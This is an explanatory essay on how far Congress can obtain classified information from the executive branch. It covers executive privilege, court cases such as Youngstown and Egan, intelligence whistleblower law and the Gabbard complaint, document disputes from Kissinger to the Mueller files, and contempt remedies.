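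Executive Functions argues that, under the present administration, outsiders can no longer treat an OLC opinion as independent legal judgement, even when the opinion is well reasoned. Earlier presidents let OLC give candid advice, including advice that a plan was illegal, and this gave its opinions some credibility. Trump's administration has removed or sidelined government lawyers who disagreed with it and has demanded personal loyalty from senior ones.

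The department's defenders can answer that administrations of both parties have held these positions. Carter, Reagan, Clinton, both Bushes, Obama and Trump all kept White House advisers from testifying, and Reno, a Democratic appointee, built on an opinion Smith wrote for a Republican president. The doctrine is therefore hard to dismiss as an excuse invented for one scandal. Support from both parties is weaker evidence that the doctrine is correct, since every president benefits from it. Congress also tends to judge disputes in which it has a stake, as the House tried to do in the telephone company dispute.

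The best argument for executive privilege is that officials need to be able to give frank advice. A president deciding whether to cancel a failing weapon should hear from the people who think it is failing, and some of them might keep quiet if they expected to have to defend their words at a televised hearing. That justifies protecting the advice for a time, but not hiding the test results it was based on.

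## Can Congress pass a law that gives it the secrets?

Congress can pass a law ordering officials to hand over classified information, and it has passed several that come close. A president who disobeys a statute is in a wealler legal position than one who refuses a committee's subpoena. But presidents can veto such bills, and most of those that are enacted leave the executive branch some discretion over what it shares. The courts have given no lasting answer on whether a president may disobey a law that allows no such discretion.

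### What a statute changes

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6 to 3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that judges now use as the starting point for most disputes about presidential power. He sorted presidents' actions by what Congress had said about them:

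- When Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest, because it includes whatever Congress can delegate.
- When Congress has been silent, the president must rely on the office's own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the branches may share authority and events often decide the outcome.
- When Congress has forbidden the action, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". Judges can uphold the action only if they find that the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

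A law ordering disclosure would put a refusal in the last category. The president would have to show both that the Constitution gives the office some power over secrets and that Congress cannot limit that power, even though Congress makes rules for the armed forces and created most of the agencies that produce the secrets.

Presidents can win such cases. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the State Department ignore a statute that allowed Americans born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" listed as their birthplace in their passports. The majority held that only the president can recognise foreign governments and their territory. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that the Court had never accepted a president's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs. But the majority declined to endorse a broader presidential claim to control diplomacy, and its main reason was that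 the country must speak to other governments with one voice, which doesn't apply to a confidential report to a committee because the report isn't addressed to other governments.

An older case helps Congress more. After Richard Nixon resigned, Congress passed a law that put about 42 million pages of his papers and 880 tapes in government custody, and Nixon claimed that it violated executive privilege. The Supreme Court upheld the law 7 to 2 in 1977. It asked how much the law kept the executive branch from doing its work, and whether Congress had good enough reasons for it. Under that test, a statute can override some presidential confidentiality. However, the law left the papers with archivists inside the executive branch, and neither Gerald Ford nor Jimmy Carter opposed it. A law that sent a current military secret to a hostile committee would be harder to defend.

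### The submarine base worker

Presidents' lawyers rely heavily on Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington state that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record, which included convictions for assault and for illegally possessing a gun. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears complaints from federal employees. The Supreme Court held that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

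Blackmun wrote that the president's authority to classify national security information and control access to it "flows primarily" from the command of the armed forces and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". The Justice Department treats this as evidence that Congress cannot take control of the information away from the president. But the passage means only that the president can use the power while Congress is silent. Blackmun did not say what happens when Congress objects, and he was discussing only which employees the executive branch should trust.

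Later in the opinion he wrote that "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", courts have been reluctant to intrude on the executive's authority in military and national security affairs. He then searched the civil service laws for signs that Congress had given the board this power. He would have had little need to do so if Congress lacked the authority to grant it. Justice Byron White's dissent in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which two other justices joined, was also based on what those statutes provided.

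The qualifier helps Congress, but it is not a ruling in Congress's favour. Blackmun was describing how judges usually behave, and no statute in the case contradicted the president. *Egan* is therefore weak authority for either side in a dispute over a law that orders disclosure.

### The nondisclosure forms

A case about such a law reached the Supreme Court the next year. Reagan's administration had required employees with access to secrets to sign nondisclosure forms that covered "classifiable" as well as classified information. Employees complained that they could not tell what "classifiable" meant. In December 1987 Congress added section 630 to a spending law. It barred agencies for one year from spending money to enforce any form that used the word, obstructed secure communication between employees and members of Congress, or interfered with Congress's right to obtain information.

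Agencies complied only in part. After the law passed, several had about 43,000 employees sign one of the forms. The director of central intelligence kept using another for three months, with an added paragraph promising to apply it consistently with the law. A document released by the CIA describes such steps as a temporary accommodation that avoided an immediate need to decide whether section 630 was constitutional.

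The American Foreign Service Association, which represents diplomats, sued along with seven members of Congress. The case went to Judge Oliver Gasch, who had deferred to Ford over the FBI's letters to AT&T. In May 1988 he ruled that the association had the right to sue but the members of Congress did not. He assumed that officials had broken the law, but struck it down as an unconstitutional restriction on the president's power. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Appellees*, he found the clauses about Congress particularly objectionable. The department itself argued, slightly more narrowly, that Congress could not deprive the president of "all control" over whether to disclose secrets to Congress, which leaves room for a law that takes away some control.

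In *American Foreign Service Assn. v. Garfinkel* (1989), the Supreme Court vacated Gasch's ruling, which left it with no legal force. By then the administration had removed "classifiable" from the forms. Both sides also seemed to agree that the clauses about Congress only preserved rights that employees already had, and nobody had identified an employee whom the forms had stopped from talking to Congress. Lawyers for the Senate and for House leaders had argued that this part of the case was not ready for a decision. The justices told Gasch's court not to rule on the constitutional powers of the two branches "unless it finds it imperative to do so". By the time of Gasch's 1990 opinion in *American Foreign Service Ass'n v. Garfinkel*, only one plaintiff and one legal theory remained, and the case ended without a ruling on the constitutional question.

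In 2014 the Congressional Research Service concluded that no court had definitively settled how far Congress can regulate access to national security information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Disclosure of FISA Court Opinions*, which summarises the analysis, adds that no court had ever ruled a statute regulating classification unconstitutional. That is true only if Gasch's vacated decision is not counted. The Service thought that a law ordering officials to publish a secret court's opinions unredacted might go too far. A law that sent the same opinions only to a congressional committee should be easier to defend, because they would stay secret.

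### Laws that already require disclosure

Congress often adds a clause to a secrecy law stating that the law does not authorize withholding information from Congress. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts classified records from disclosure but states that its exemptions do not apply to Congress. The National Security Act has a similar clause for the intelligence committees, so officials cannot use that act to argue that telling the committees would be an "unauthorized disclosure". These clauses prevent officials from using the secrecy laws to justify withholding information from Congress, but they do not require disclosure or resolve a president's claim that the Constitution permits withholding.

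The National Security Act orders intelligence agencies to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" and to give them the material they request. But this duty applies only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". An official who withholds a report can therefore claim to be obeying the law, and a judge might never reach the constitutional question.

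Congress has accepted other exceptions to get bills signed. In 2009 Barack Obama's administration threatened to veto a bill that would have ended the practice of telling only the Gang of Eight about some covert operations, and Congress settled for a weaker rule. In 2010 Congress required the president to publish the annual intelligence budget request, which had been secret, but let him waive the requirement on national security grounds. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the president had still not used the waiver several years later. A law with an exception can apparently work when the executive branch does not care much about the secret. Divoll blames Congress for the larger pattern, arguing that its laws and informal deals have "let the President run the show".

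When Congress imposes a firmer duty, a president can sign the bill and issue a signing statement, a written comment on how the executive branch will interpret it. In December 2001 George W. Bush signed an intelligence bill that required written reports to the committees, but in his signing statement he claimed a constitutional right to withhold information that could harm national security or foreign relations. He made a similar claim in 2006 when he signed a law requiring audits of the FBI's surveillance powers. A signing statement does not change the law, and judges need not follow it. It mainly affects the agencies, where officials learn from it that the president will support them if they withhold something.

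### The Nuccio affair and two bills

The most direct conflict over such a law grew out of a disclosure by Richard Nuccio, who worked on Guatemala at the State Department. In 1995 he told Representative Robert Torricelli, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, that a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll had links to the killings of an American innkeeper and a captured guerrilla married to an American lawyer. Torricelli made the allegations public. In late 1996, soon after OLC advised that employees could not decide for themselves that a member of Congress needed to know a secret, the CIA's director took away Nuccio's access to sensitive intelligence. Nuccio left the government the next year.

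Senators rejected OLC's position in March 1998, when they voted 93 to 1 for S. 1668, a bill to protect employees and contractors who gave Congress classified evidence of misconduct. The bill covered those who reasonably believed the information was direct and specific evidence of a violation of law, gross waste or another listed abuse. It also required the president to tell employees and contractors that such disclosures were lawful. The bill's supporters argued that the Constitution divides power over national security information between the branches, so Congress could decide how its own committees heard about wrongdoing.

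In testimony the Department of Justice published as *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998), Randolph Moss of OLC told the House Intelligence Committee that the bill was unconstitutional. He argued that it would let any employee with access to secrets overrule the president, however much harm the disclosure might do. He also said that Congress could not weigh its needs against the president's in advance, and that the branches should keep bargaining case by case. He quoted *Egan* on the president's authority but left out the words "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

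Moss's strongest point is about individual employees. A junior analyst may not know that a document could expose an agent, and could tell a member of Congress about it before anyone had warned either of them. His objection to general rules is weaker, since Congress often weighs competing interests in advance when it legislates. Bargaining also does little good if Congress does not know there is anything to bargain over.

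Moss approved of a House bill, H.R. 3829, that sent complaints through an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. In exceptional cases an agency head could refuse to pass on a complaint but would have to tell the intelligence committees why.

### How the 1998 Act works

Congress based the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 on the House bill but removed the agency head's power to block a complaint. It also added a finding that no law required employees to get permission before telling the intelligence committees about wrongdoing. Bill Clinton signed the act but stated that it did not limit his constitutional authority to control the disclosure of secrets to Congress.

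Congress has amended the procedure since. For complaints to the inspector general who covers all the intelligence agencies, it now works as follows:

1. An employee or contractor sends the inspector general a complaint about an "urgent concern". This can be a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal for reporting such things.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
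3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may take it to the committees directly.
5. Before doing so, the employee must notify the director through the inspector general, and then obtain and follow the director's instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

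The last step is the weakest because the law sets no deadline for the director's instructions and bars judges from reviewing what the director or the inspector general does under the procedure.

The inspector general can also have trouble finding out what happened. Christopher Fox, who has led the office since October 2025, told the House Intelligence Committee in *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026) that the office had received 52 urgent-concern complaints over five fiscal years, and that agency delays had undermined its reviews. He described a January 2026 complaint about an agency's investigation of employees who had handled a sensitive allegation. When his staff asked the agency's own inspector general about any reviews of the matter, that office said it knew of no relevant documents, although it had started its own review eight days earlier. Fox had to rule on the complaint on the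 14th day without being confident that he had the evidence he needed. The law entitles his office to classified material, but he called it "merely ornamental" without enforcement.

### The Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire did not forward it to Congress within seven days. He asked for legal advice, and OLC told him on September 3 that the law did not require him to forward it.

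OLC argued that the complaint was not an "urgent concern", because a president's call to a foreign leader was diplomacy, not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. It did not call the law unconstitutional. Its reading had some basis in the text, which then covered only activities within the director's "responsibility and authority". But the reading let the executive branch's lawyers overrule the inspector general, the official Congress had chosen to assess complaints. Dozens of inspectors general protested that OLC's opinion would discourage people from reporting misconduct.

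Congress got the complaint anyway. On September 9 Atkinson told the House Intelligence Committee that the complaint existed but did not disclose its contents. The committee issued a subpoena, and the Senate unanimously called for the complaint's release. The administration delivered it on September 25, the day after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry. Political pressure probably did more than the statute to get the complaint released, but without the statute Atkinson might never have been able to alert the committee.

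Congress later closed the gap OLC had used. The definition of an "urgent concern" now covers intelligence activities "of the Federal Government", and the inspector general has "sole authority" to decide whether a complaint meets it. A president could still resist by making a constitutional claim.

Anyone considering a complaint now has to take into account what happened to the people involved in this one. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. Six years later the intelligence director's office accused him, in ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), of helping to manufacture a conspiracy. Two days after that, the office confirmed that it had asked the Justice Department to open a criminal investigation. According to The Standing's *DNI Gabbard sends DOJ criminal referrals targeting Trump-impeachment whistleblower* (2026), the request named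 both Atkinson and the whistleblower, and the documents released with it contained no direct evidence of a crime.

### The Gabbard complaint

In spring 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. It alleged that officials had restricted distribution of a highly classified report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime for the same reason. The law made Gabbard responsible for telling the employee how to contact Congress, so the procedure depended on the cooperation of the person accused.

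The employee's lawyers gave their account in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). On June 4, 2025, the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether they were credible. Five days later, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible and still could not assess the second. Neither finding removed the employee's right to go to the committees. The employee asked for Gabbard's instructions on June 6, and the inspector general's office repeated the request at least monthly, but eight months later the employee still had not received them.

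Gabbard denied hiding the complaint. According to a CNN story carried by KRDO, Fox wrote that she told him in December she had not known about the request. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* reported that she also blamed the employee for putting highly sensitive intelligence in the complaint, which meant the inspector general had to keep it in a safe. The employee's lawyers answered that the original complaint was one page long and contained no such intelligence, and investigators had asked for the rest. Gabbard's general counsel argued that the law set no deadline for the instructions. That is correct, but a right to contact Congress means little if the director can postpone it indefinitely.

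In early February 2026 Fox had the complaint hand-delivered to the Gang of Eight, who could read it but had to return it and could not take notes. Members saw a heavily redacted version, according to Nextgov's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). Gabbard's office said this satisfied the law. Fox thought the matter was not an urgent concern but respected Johnson's decision. He also said such intelligence would normally reach Congress only through spoken briefings to the same eight members. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the complaint was not credible and defended how officials had handled it. Whistleblower Aid objected that the statute entitles the employee to approach the intelligence committees, not just their leaders.

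Members of the Gang of Eight then asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint. It reportedly concerned an intercepted conversation in which two foreigners discussed Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. The New Republic, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Gabbard's office refused on February 13 to provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege to portions" of it. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told The Daily Beast that presidents rarely use the privilege to keep information from the Gang of Eight.

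The director's office did not say in its email who had claimed the privilege. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, wrote to Gabbard to ask whether the president had claimed it, when and on what basis (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). No answer appears to have become public. Under Reagan's rules, only the president can authorise the claim, so an email from the director's office would not be enough without the president's approval.

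Warner and Himes also argued that the privilege could not apply because Kushner was not a senior official. That would be a good answer to a claim about confidential advice, but a weaker one to a claim about national security secrets, which the executive branch says the privilege also covers. Officials did say that disclosure could reveal surveillance methods, but the government could often protect those methods by editing the report or briefing the eight members in person.

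The administration also revoked the security clearance of Mark Zaid, one of the employee's lawyers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Appeals Revival of Whistleblower Lawyer’s Clearance* (2026), a federal judge ordered it to restore his clearance in December 2025, in a case involving what the judge called "the government's retribution", and the administration appealed. Employees with classified complaints need lawyers with clearances, and *Egan* gives officials wide discretion over those clearances.

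Even if Trump personally claimed the privilege, a lawsuit over the report might not settle whether he could disobey a disclosure law. The whistleblower statute gives employees a right to submit a complaint, but it does not require an agency to hand over the underlying intelligence. Members seeking that intelligence would have to rely on the general duty to keep the committees informed, which has an exception for exceptionally sensitive matters. To force a constitutional ruling, Congress would need a law with no exceptions that specified the material, the members who would receive it and the delivery date. A president would probably veto such a bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

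## How have past fights over secret documents ended?

Few laws force officials to hand over secrets, so committees have mostly had to bargain for them. They did so in four disputes between 1975 and 2019, over papers on covert action, diplomacy, interrogation and foreign intelligence. In two, the committee threatened a senior official and within weeks got part of what it wanted, or a promise of it. In the other two, the White House appears to have kept nearly everything in dispute, and in one of those the president never formally claimed executive privilege.

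### Kissinger and the covert action papers

In July 1975 the House set up a select committee under Otis Pike, a New York Democrat, to investigate the intelligence agencies. It had to finish by January 31, 1976, so officials could defeat it by delaying. "Nothing is ever refused," Pike told his colleagues, "things just are not delivered." In its final report, the committee described pages blank except for a Top Secret stamp, and a "dribble treatment" in which one or two documents arrived each day for weeks.

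On September 12 the administration stopped giving Pike's committee classified information and demanded the return of what it already had, after the committee decided to publish four words about the 1973 Middle East war that officials wanted to keep secret. Pike eventually defused the crisis by establishing a procedure for declassifying information, according to Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi in *The CIA's Constitutional Crisis*. The committee could later tell the White House that it would not publish new material without following the agreed procedure.

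The committee approved seven more subpoenas on November 6 and gave officials until November 11 to comply. They complied fully with four. The other three demanded:

- every State Department recommendation since January 1961 for covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad
- the decisions since January 1965 of the 40 Committee, the White House panel that approved the most sensitive covert actions, and of its predecessors
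- papers since May 1972 on compliance with two arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union

On November 14 the committee voted to recommend that the House hold Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in contempt over all three. The House Select Committee on Intelligence's *Draft Report Citing Henry A. Kissinger* gives the vote on the State Department papers as 10 to 2, though another account has 10 to 3. The Los Angeles Times reported that members rejected, by 9 to 2, a milder motion asking the full House only to direct Kissinger to hand over the papers.

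President Gerald Ford claimed executive privilege over only one of the three sets of subpoenaed papers, the State Department's. He wrote in *Letter From President Ford to the Chairman of the House Select Committee* that these papers contained advice to Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon, and sensitive military and diplomatic assessments. None came from his own administration. Ford replied on the other two sets that the committee had addressed its subpoenas to the national security adviser, a post Kissinger had left on November 3, and that the National Security Council's staff were still searching for papers and delivering them. Antonin Scalia, a future Supreme Court justice who then headed the Office of Legal Counsel, appeared for the administration the next day and asked the committee to reconsider. His testimony is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

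Ford was probably right that the committee had named the wrong official in two of its three resolutions. But the threat still worked. By December 2 Pike was satisfied with the response to every subpoena except one about covert action, and on December 8 the committee filed its contempt report. The next day three members and two aides went to the White House to settle what they could see. On December 10, Fisher reports, they received a briefing at which a National Security Council aide read to them word for word from the covert action documents. Pike then told the House that the White House was in "substantial compliance", and the committee dropped the contempt case 34 days after it had approved the subpoenas. (Accounts differ on whether the last papers in dispute were the State Department's recommendations or the 40 Committee's decisions. The two overlapped, because the department sent its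 recommendations to that panel.)

Under the compromise, Ford kept the documents but the committee heard what was in them. Its staff analysed every official approval of covert action since 1965, which the committee believed neither branch had done before. Interference in foreign elections was the largest category, at 32 percent of the approvals. The committee credited this result to a subpoena that it had taken "to the brink of contempt enforcement".

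Pike's threat may have been weaker than it looked. Staff advised Thomas Morgan, who chaired the House International Relations Committee, in a memorandum that the House "would be wise to avoid" a contempt vote. They acknowledged that the State Department had not yet made a strong case for secrecy, but the 1974 ruling on Nixon's tapes favoured the president, and losing in court could weaken every later request. They suggested censuring Kissinger, ordering him to explain his refusal to the House, or extending the life of Pike's committee so it could keep negotiating. Kissinger called the contempt threat "frivolous" but complained that it was raising doubts about the United States all over the world. Both sides therefore had good reason to settle before the House voted.

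The House never formally issued the committee's report, but it leaked to the *Village Voice* in February 1976 and later came up in the wiretap case.

### The Haiti papers

The Clinton administration gave up much less in 1996. The White House offered Benjamin Gilman, the Republican chairman of the House International Relations Committee, only four of the National Security Council documents on Haiti that his committee had subpoenaed.

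In September, Attorney General Janet Reno signed her opinion supporting the refusal, and in early October Congress went home to campaign. The House never voted on contempt, and neither side went to court. Republicans kept their majority in the November election, so the committee could have issued a new subpoena in January. There appears to be no public record of the committee later receiving the withheld papers. The two sides may have settled privately, perhaps with a briefing like the one Pike's committee received, but judging by the public record, the president won almost completely.

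The timing helped the White House, because a committee that receives a final refusal two weeks before adjournment can't credibly threaten a House vote. Gilman's committee had also asked for records of talks with foreign leaders, and its claim to those was weaker than the claim Pike's committee had to the covert action decisions. A second subpoena limited to what American officials knew about Haiti's death squads would have been harder to refuse.

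### The papers missing from the CIA study

In the third dispute, the committee got a great deal of material, but not what the White House withheld. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) began with a 14 to 1 vote in March 2009. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff work in a building the agency leased, on computers it supplied. By July 2012 it had delivered more than six million pages there. The committee approved the study 9 to 6 that December, and in April 2014 it voted 11 to 3 to send the summary to President Barack Obama for declassification.

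The Senate Intelligence Committee never received about 9,400 documents that it learned of in 2009, according to *Despite Vows Of Help, White House Withholds Thousands Of Documents*, a McClatchy investigation carried by The National Memo. The White House had withheld them for five years, although Obama had not claimed executive privilege. The committee asked for them repeatedly, including three times in writing in 2013, and got no answer. In a related dispute, 920 documents disappeared from the committee's computers. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the chair, recalled that the CIA said in 2010 that the White House had ordered their removal. The Intercept (2014) asked whether the CIA had removed them in deference to a claim of privilege, as Senator Mark Udall and the agency's own general counsel had suggested.

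The White House didn't deny withholding papers. Jay Carney, Obama's spokesman, compared them with the six million pages the committee had received and said "It's really small", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House withheld documents from Senate torture probe*. That comparison is misleading because it measures documents against pages, and one document can run to hundreds of pages. It also assumes that the missing papers were no more important than the rest. Nobody has said publicly what they contain, but the White House presumably held them back because they concerned the White House, and the study didn't settle when President George W. Bush learned of the interrogation techniques. CIA records indicated that the agency's directors had not briefed him on the techniques before April 2006. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had personally approved them in 2002, but a former CIA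 lawyer disputes that in a memoir. White House papers would be an obvious place to look for the answer.

Obama never had to claim the privilege because the committee apparently never subpoenaed these papers. Jonathan Landay, one of the McClatchy reporters, told The Real News that presidents have historically waited to claim it until Congress issued a subpoena or threatened to. This fits William Barr's 1989 advice that only a subpoena calls for a formal claim. Feinstein had reasons to avoid a confrontation, since she and Obama were both Democrats and she needed the administration's help to declassify the summary. The refusal therefore came with no stated ground and no presidential decision, and it left nothing for a court to review.

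### Twelve categories of Mueller material

The fourth dispute moved much faster. In 2019 the special counsel Robert Mueller finished investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, and Adam Schiff, the Democratic chair of the House Intelligence Committee, wanted the intelligence that Mueller's team had gathered. After about six weeks of talks with the Justice Department, Schiff subpoenaed Barr, by then attorney general for the second time. The House Intelligence Committee (2019) announced on May 8 that Barr had until May 15 to hand over all the foreign intelligence and counterintelligence material, the unredacted report, and the underlying evidence.

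The department did not comply by then. On May 8, President Donald Trump had made a protective claim of privilege over Mueller's files in response to a similar subpoena from the House Judiciary Committee, which voted the same day to hold Barr in contempt. Schiff scheduled a vote for May 22 on an "enforcement action" against Barr or the department, but did not say what the action would be.

On May 21 the department offered to share documents if the committee took no action against Barr (AP, *Justice Department offers to share Mueller documents to avoid House action*, 2019). Stephen Boyd, who handled the department's relations with Congress, warned in the letter that the department probably could not keep working with the committee after a contempt finding (Bangor Daily News, *Justice Department, House intelligence panel strike a deal for redacted Mueller materials*, 2019).

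The next day, Schiff postponed the vote. In return, the department agreed to begin handing over twelve categories of intelligence material and to finish by the end of the following week, PBS reported. In a post quoted in the ABA Journal's *Mueller materials will be released to House committee, its chairman announces* (2019), Schiff wrote that the subpoena would stay in effect and that the committee would enforce it if the department failed to comply with the full request.

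Keeping the subpoena in force was sensible, because the twelve categories were only the first part of a very broad demand. The deal shows that a scheduled vote can produce an offer within two weeks. It is weaker evidence of how much the committee finally read, since promised documents may not be delivered.

### The four disputes compared

| | Kissinger, 1975 | Haiti, 1996 | CIA study, 2009–14 | Mueller files, 2019 |
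|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents sought | Covert action and arms-control papers | National Security Council papers on abuses in Haiti | About 9,400 documents kept out of the study | Foreign intelligence material, the full report and its evidence |
| Ground of refusal | Privilege for advice to earlier presidents; wrong official named | Privilege for foreign affairs and internal advice | None formally stated | No final claim; a protective claim covered Mueller's files |
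| Votes | Committee for contempt, 10–2 | No House vote on contempt | 14–1 to begin the study; apparently none on the missing papers | Enforcement vote postponed |
| Time | 34 days from subpoenas to settlement | No public settlement | More than five years without the papers | 14 days from subpoena to deal |
| What Congress saw | Many papers, and a briefing read from others | Four documents offered | Six million other pages, but not these | A promise of twelve categories |

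When Congress got anything, it got only part of what it wanted, and usually late. Pike's committee had about seven weeks left when it heard the last covert action papers read aloud. The fight over the FBI's wiretap letters followed the same pattern.

Congress seems to have got better results mainly when it made a specific threat. Pike and Schiff each named an official and set a date for a vote that could embarrass the administration. Feinstein did neither for the missing documents, and Gilman ran out of time. Party also mattered, but partisan hostility was not enough on its own, since Gilman, like Pike and Schiff, faced a president of the other party.

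Narrow requests probably help, though the evidence for this is thinner. Schiff's subpoena was extremely broad, and the deal became possible when the two sides agreed to start with twelve categories. The 40 Committee papers covered ten years, but they were the records of one small panel, so officials knew exactly what to look for. A precise request achieves little if Congress can't threaten to enforce it. In 2005 Senator John Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for more than 100 specific documents cited in an internal CIA report on interrogation. In his *Additional Views*, published with the study, he recalled that the CIA refused to cooperate. He was in the minority and could not force a vote.

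Four cases are too few to prove much, but Fisher describes five more from the same period, in which House committees threatened cabinet secretaries with contempt:

- In 1975 Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused to name the companies that had been asked to join a boycott of Israel. He released the papers after a subcommittee voted 10 to 5 for contempt.
- Joseph Califano, the health secretary, withheld drug companies' manufacturing secrets in 1978. A subcommittee voted 9 to 8 for contempt, and about a month later he handed them over.
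- Energy Secretary Charles Duncan offered in 1980 to let two members read papers about a fee on imported oil. The subcommittee refused, voted 8 to 0 for contempt and saw everything within about two weeks.
- His successor, James Edwards, faced a contempt vote in 1981 over a contract to subsidise an oil shale plant. He delivered thirteen boxes of documents, but only after the government had signed the contract.
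- Interior Secretary James Watt gave way in 1982 over the Canadian investment documents for which Reagan had claimed privilege. After contempt votes of 11 to 6 and 23 to 19, members read the last seven in a secure room. They could take notes but could not make copies or bring staff.

These cases are evidence that threats matter. They also show that a late victory can achieve little, since Edwards gave up his papers when the committee could no longer influence the contract. Fisher concludes that Congress can win most of the time if it has the will. That is probably too optimistic for military and intelligence secrets, because most of these papers concerned commerce, and the administration withheld only the Watt documents mainly on foreign policy grounds.

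A threat of contempt also fails when the rest of Congress won't support it. In 1976 a House subcommittee led by Bella Abzug was investigating how telegraph companies had given international messages to the National Security Agency (NSA). It subpoenaed an NSA employee, who came with a Justice Department lawyer and was allowed to say little more than a name. The subcommittee voted for contempt, but neither its parent committee nor the House upheld the charge, according to Hudec's *Provision of Cryptologic Information to the Congress*, an article written for the NSA.

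In the four main disputes, no court ruled on whether the president was entitled to withhold the papers. Such rulings are rare. Morton Rosenberg, reviewing the law for the Congressional Research Service after a 2008 ruling, counted four court decisions in information disputes between Congress and the executive branch, and only two of them reached the merits. Settlements spare both sides the risk of losing in court, but they leave the rules unresolved, so the next committee has to argue about them again.

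### Demands that Congress did not know to make

All of these disputes began with a committee that knew, at least roughly, which papers it wanted. A programme that stays completely hidden produces no subpoena or refusal, so it does not appear in the table. The pattern therefore describes only what happens after Congress asks, and does not measure how often Congress fails to ask because it does not know the secret exists.

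The interrogation programme shows how large that gap can be. The CIA began using its harsh techniques in 2002. Rockefeller learned some of the details in 2003, but the agency would not brief the full committee, and at times he could not consult his own lawyer. He later called the briefings a "box checking exercise" that let officials claim they had informed Congress. The full Senate committee first heard about the programme on September 6, 2006, hours before Bush announced it publicly. Counting only the disputes after 2009 would leave out the years when oversight could have changed how the CIA treated prisoners.

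In 2005 CIA officials destroyed videotapes of two prisoners' interrogations before anyone could demand them. Senator Angus King wrote in the same *Additional Views* that they did so out of concern that Congress might discover evidence of misconduct. The committee had to reconstruct the sessions from written cables.

Even Pike's committee, which got an excellent account of the operations that had reached the White House, missed most of the others because it asked for the 40 Committee's decisions. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who wrote an introduction to a published edition of the Pike report, pointed out that only the most sensitive and expensive operations needed the 40 Committee's approval. The CIA could approve the rest itself.

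The record is also biased in the other direction, because cooperation is rarely documented. Hudec writes that Congress showed little interest in the NSA's code-breaking before the 1970s, but that the House Appropriations Committee asked more questions than other committees and generally got whatever it requested because it controlled the agency's money. Those exchanges produced no contempt reports. The well-documented fights may therefore make the executive branch look more obstructive than it usually is towards committees that ask for information. They may also hide how much it withholds from committees that don't know what to ask for.

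During the CIA study, the committee's staff searched the agency's computers and found drafts of an internal review that confirmed some of their findings and contradicted the CIA's official response. Udall wrote that the agency had apparently supplied the drafts by mistake. CIA officers later searched the committee's computers to find out whether the staff had the review, and the agency asked the Justice Department to investigate the staff. Udall and Feinstein asked for the final version, and Udall wrote to Obama about it twice in early 2014, but the committee still did not have it by June.

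## Can Congress force an official to comply?

When bargaining fails, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute an official who defied a subpoena (criminal contempt), ask a judge to order the official to comply (a civil enforcement suit), or detain the official on its own authority (inherent contempt). Of these, only a civil suit appears to have made an administration give Congress documents that the sitting president had claimed were privileged. That suit took more than three years to produce the documents, which concerned a botched gun-smuggling investigation rather than national security.

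### Criminal contempt

Congress made it a crime to defy its subpoenas in 1857. Under the present statute, a person who "willfully makes default" on a subpoena, or who appears but refuses to answer a relevant question, commits a misdemeanour. The penalty is one to twelve months in jail and a fine of up to $100,000. A case goes through four steps:

1. The committee reports the refusal to its chamber.
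2. The full House or Senate votes on a contempt citation.
3. The Speaker of the House or the president of the Senate sends the citation to the US attorney for the District of Columbia, the chief federal prosecutor in the capital.
4. The US attorney presents the case to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges.

Cases against a president's own officials stop before they reach a grand jury. The contempt statute makes it the US attorney's "duty" to take them there, but US attorneys answer to the attorney general and the president.

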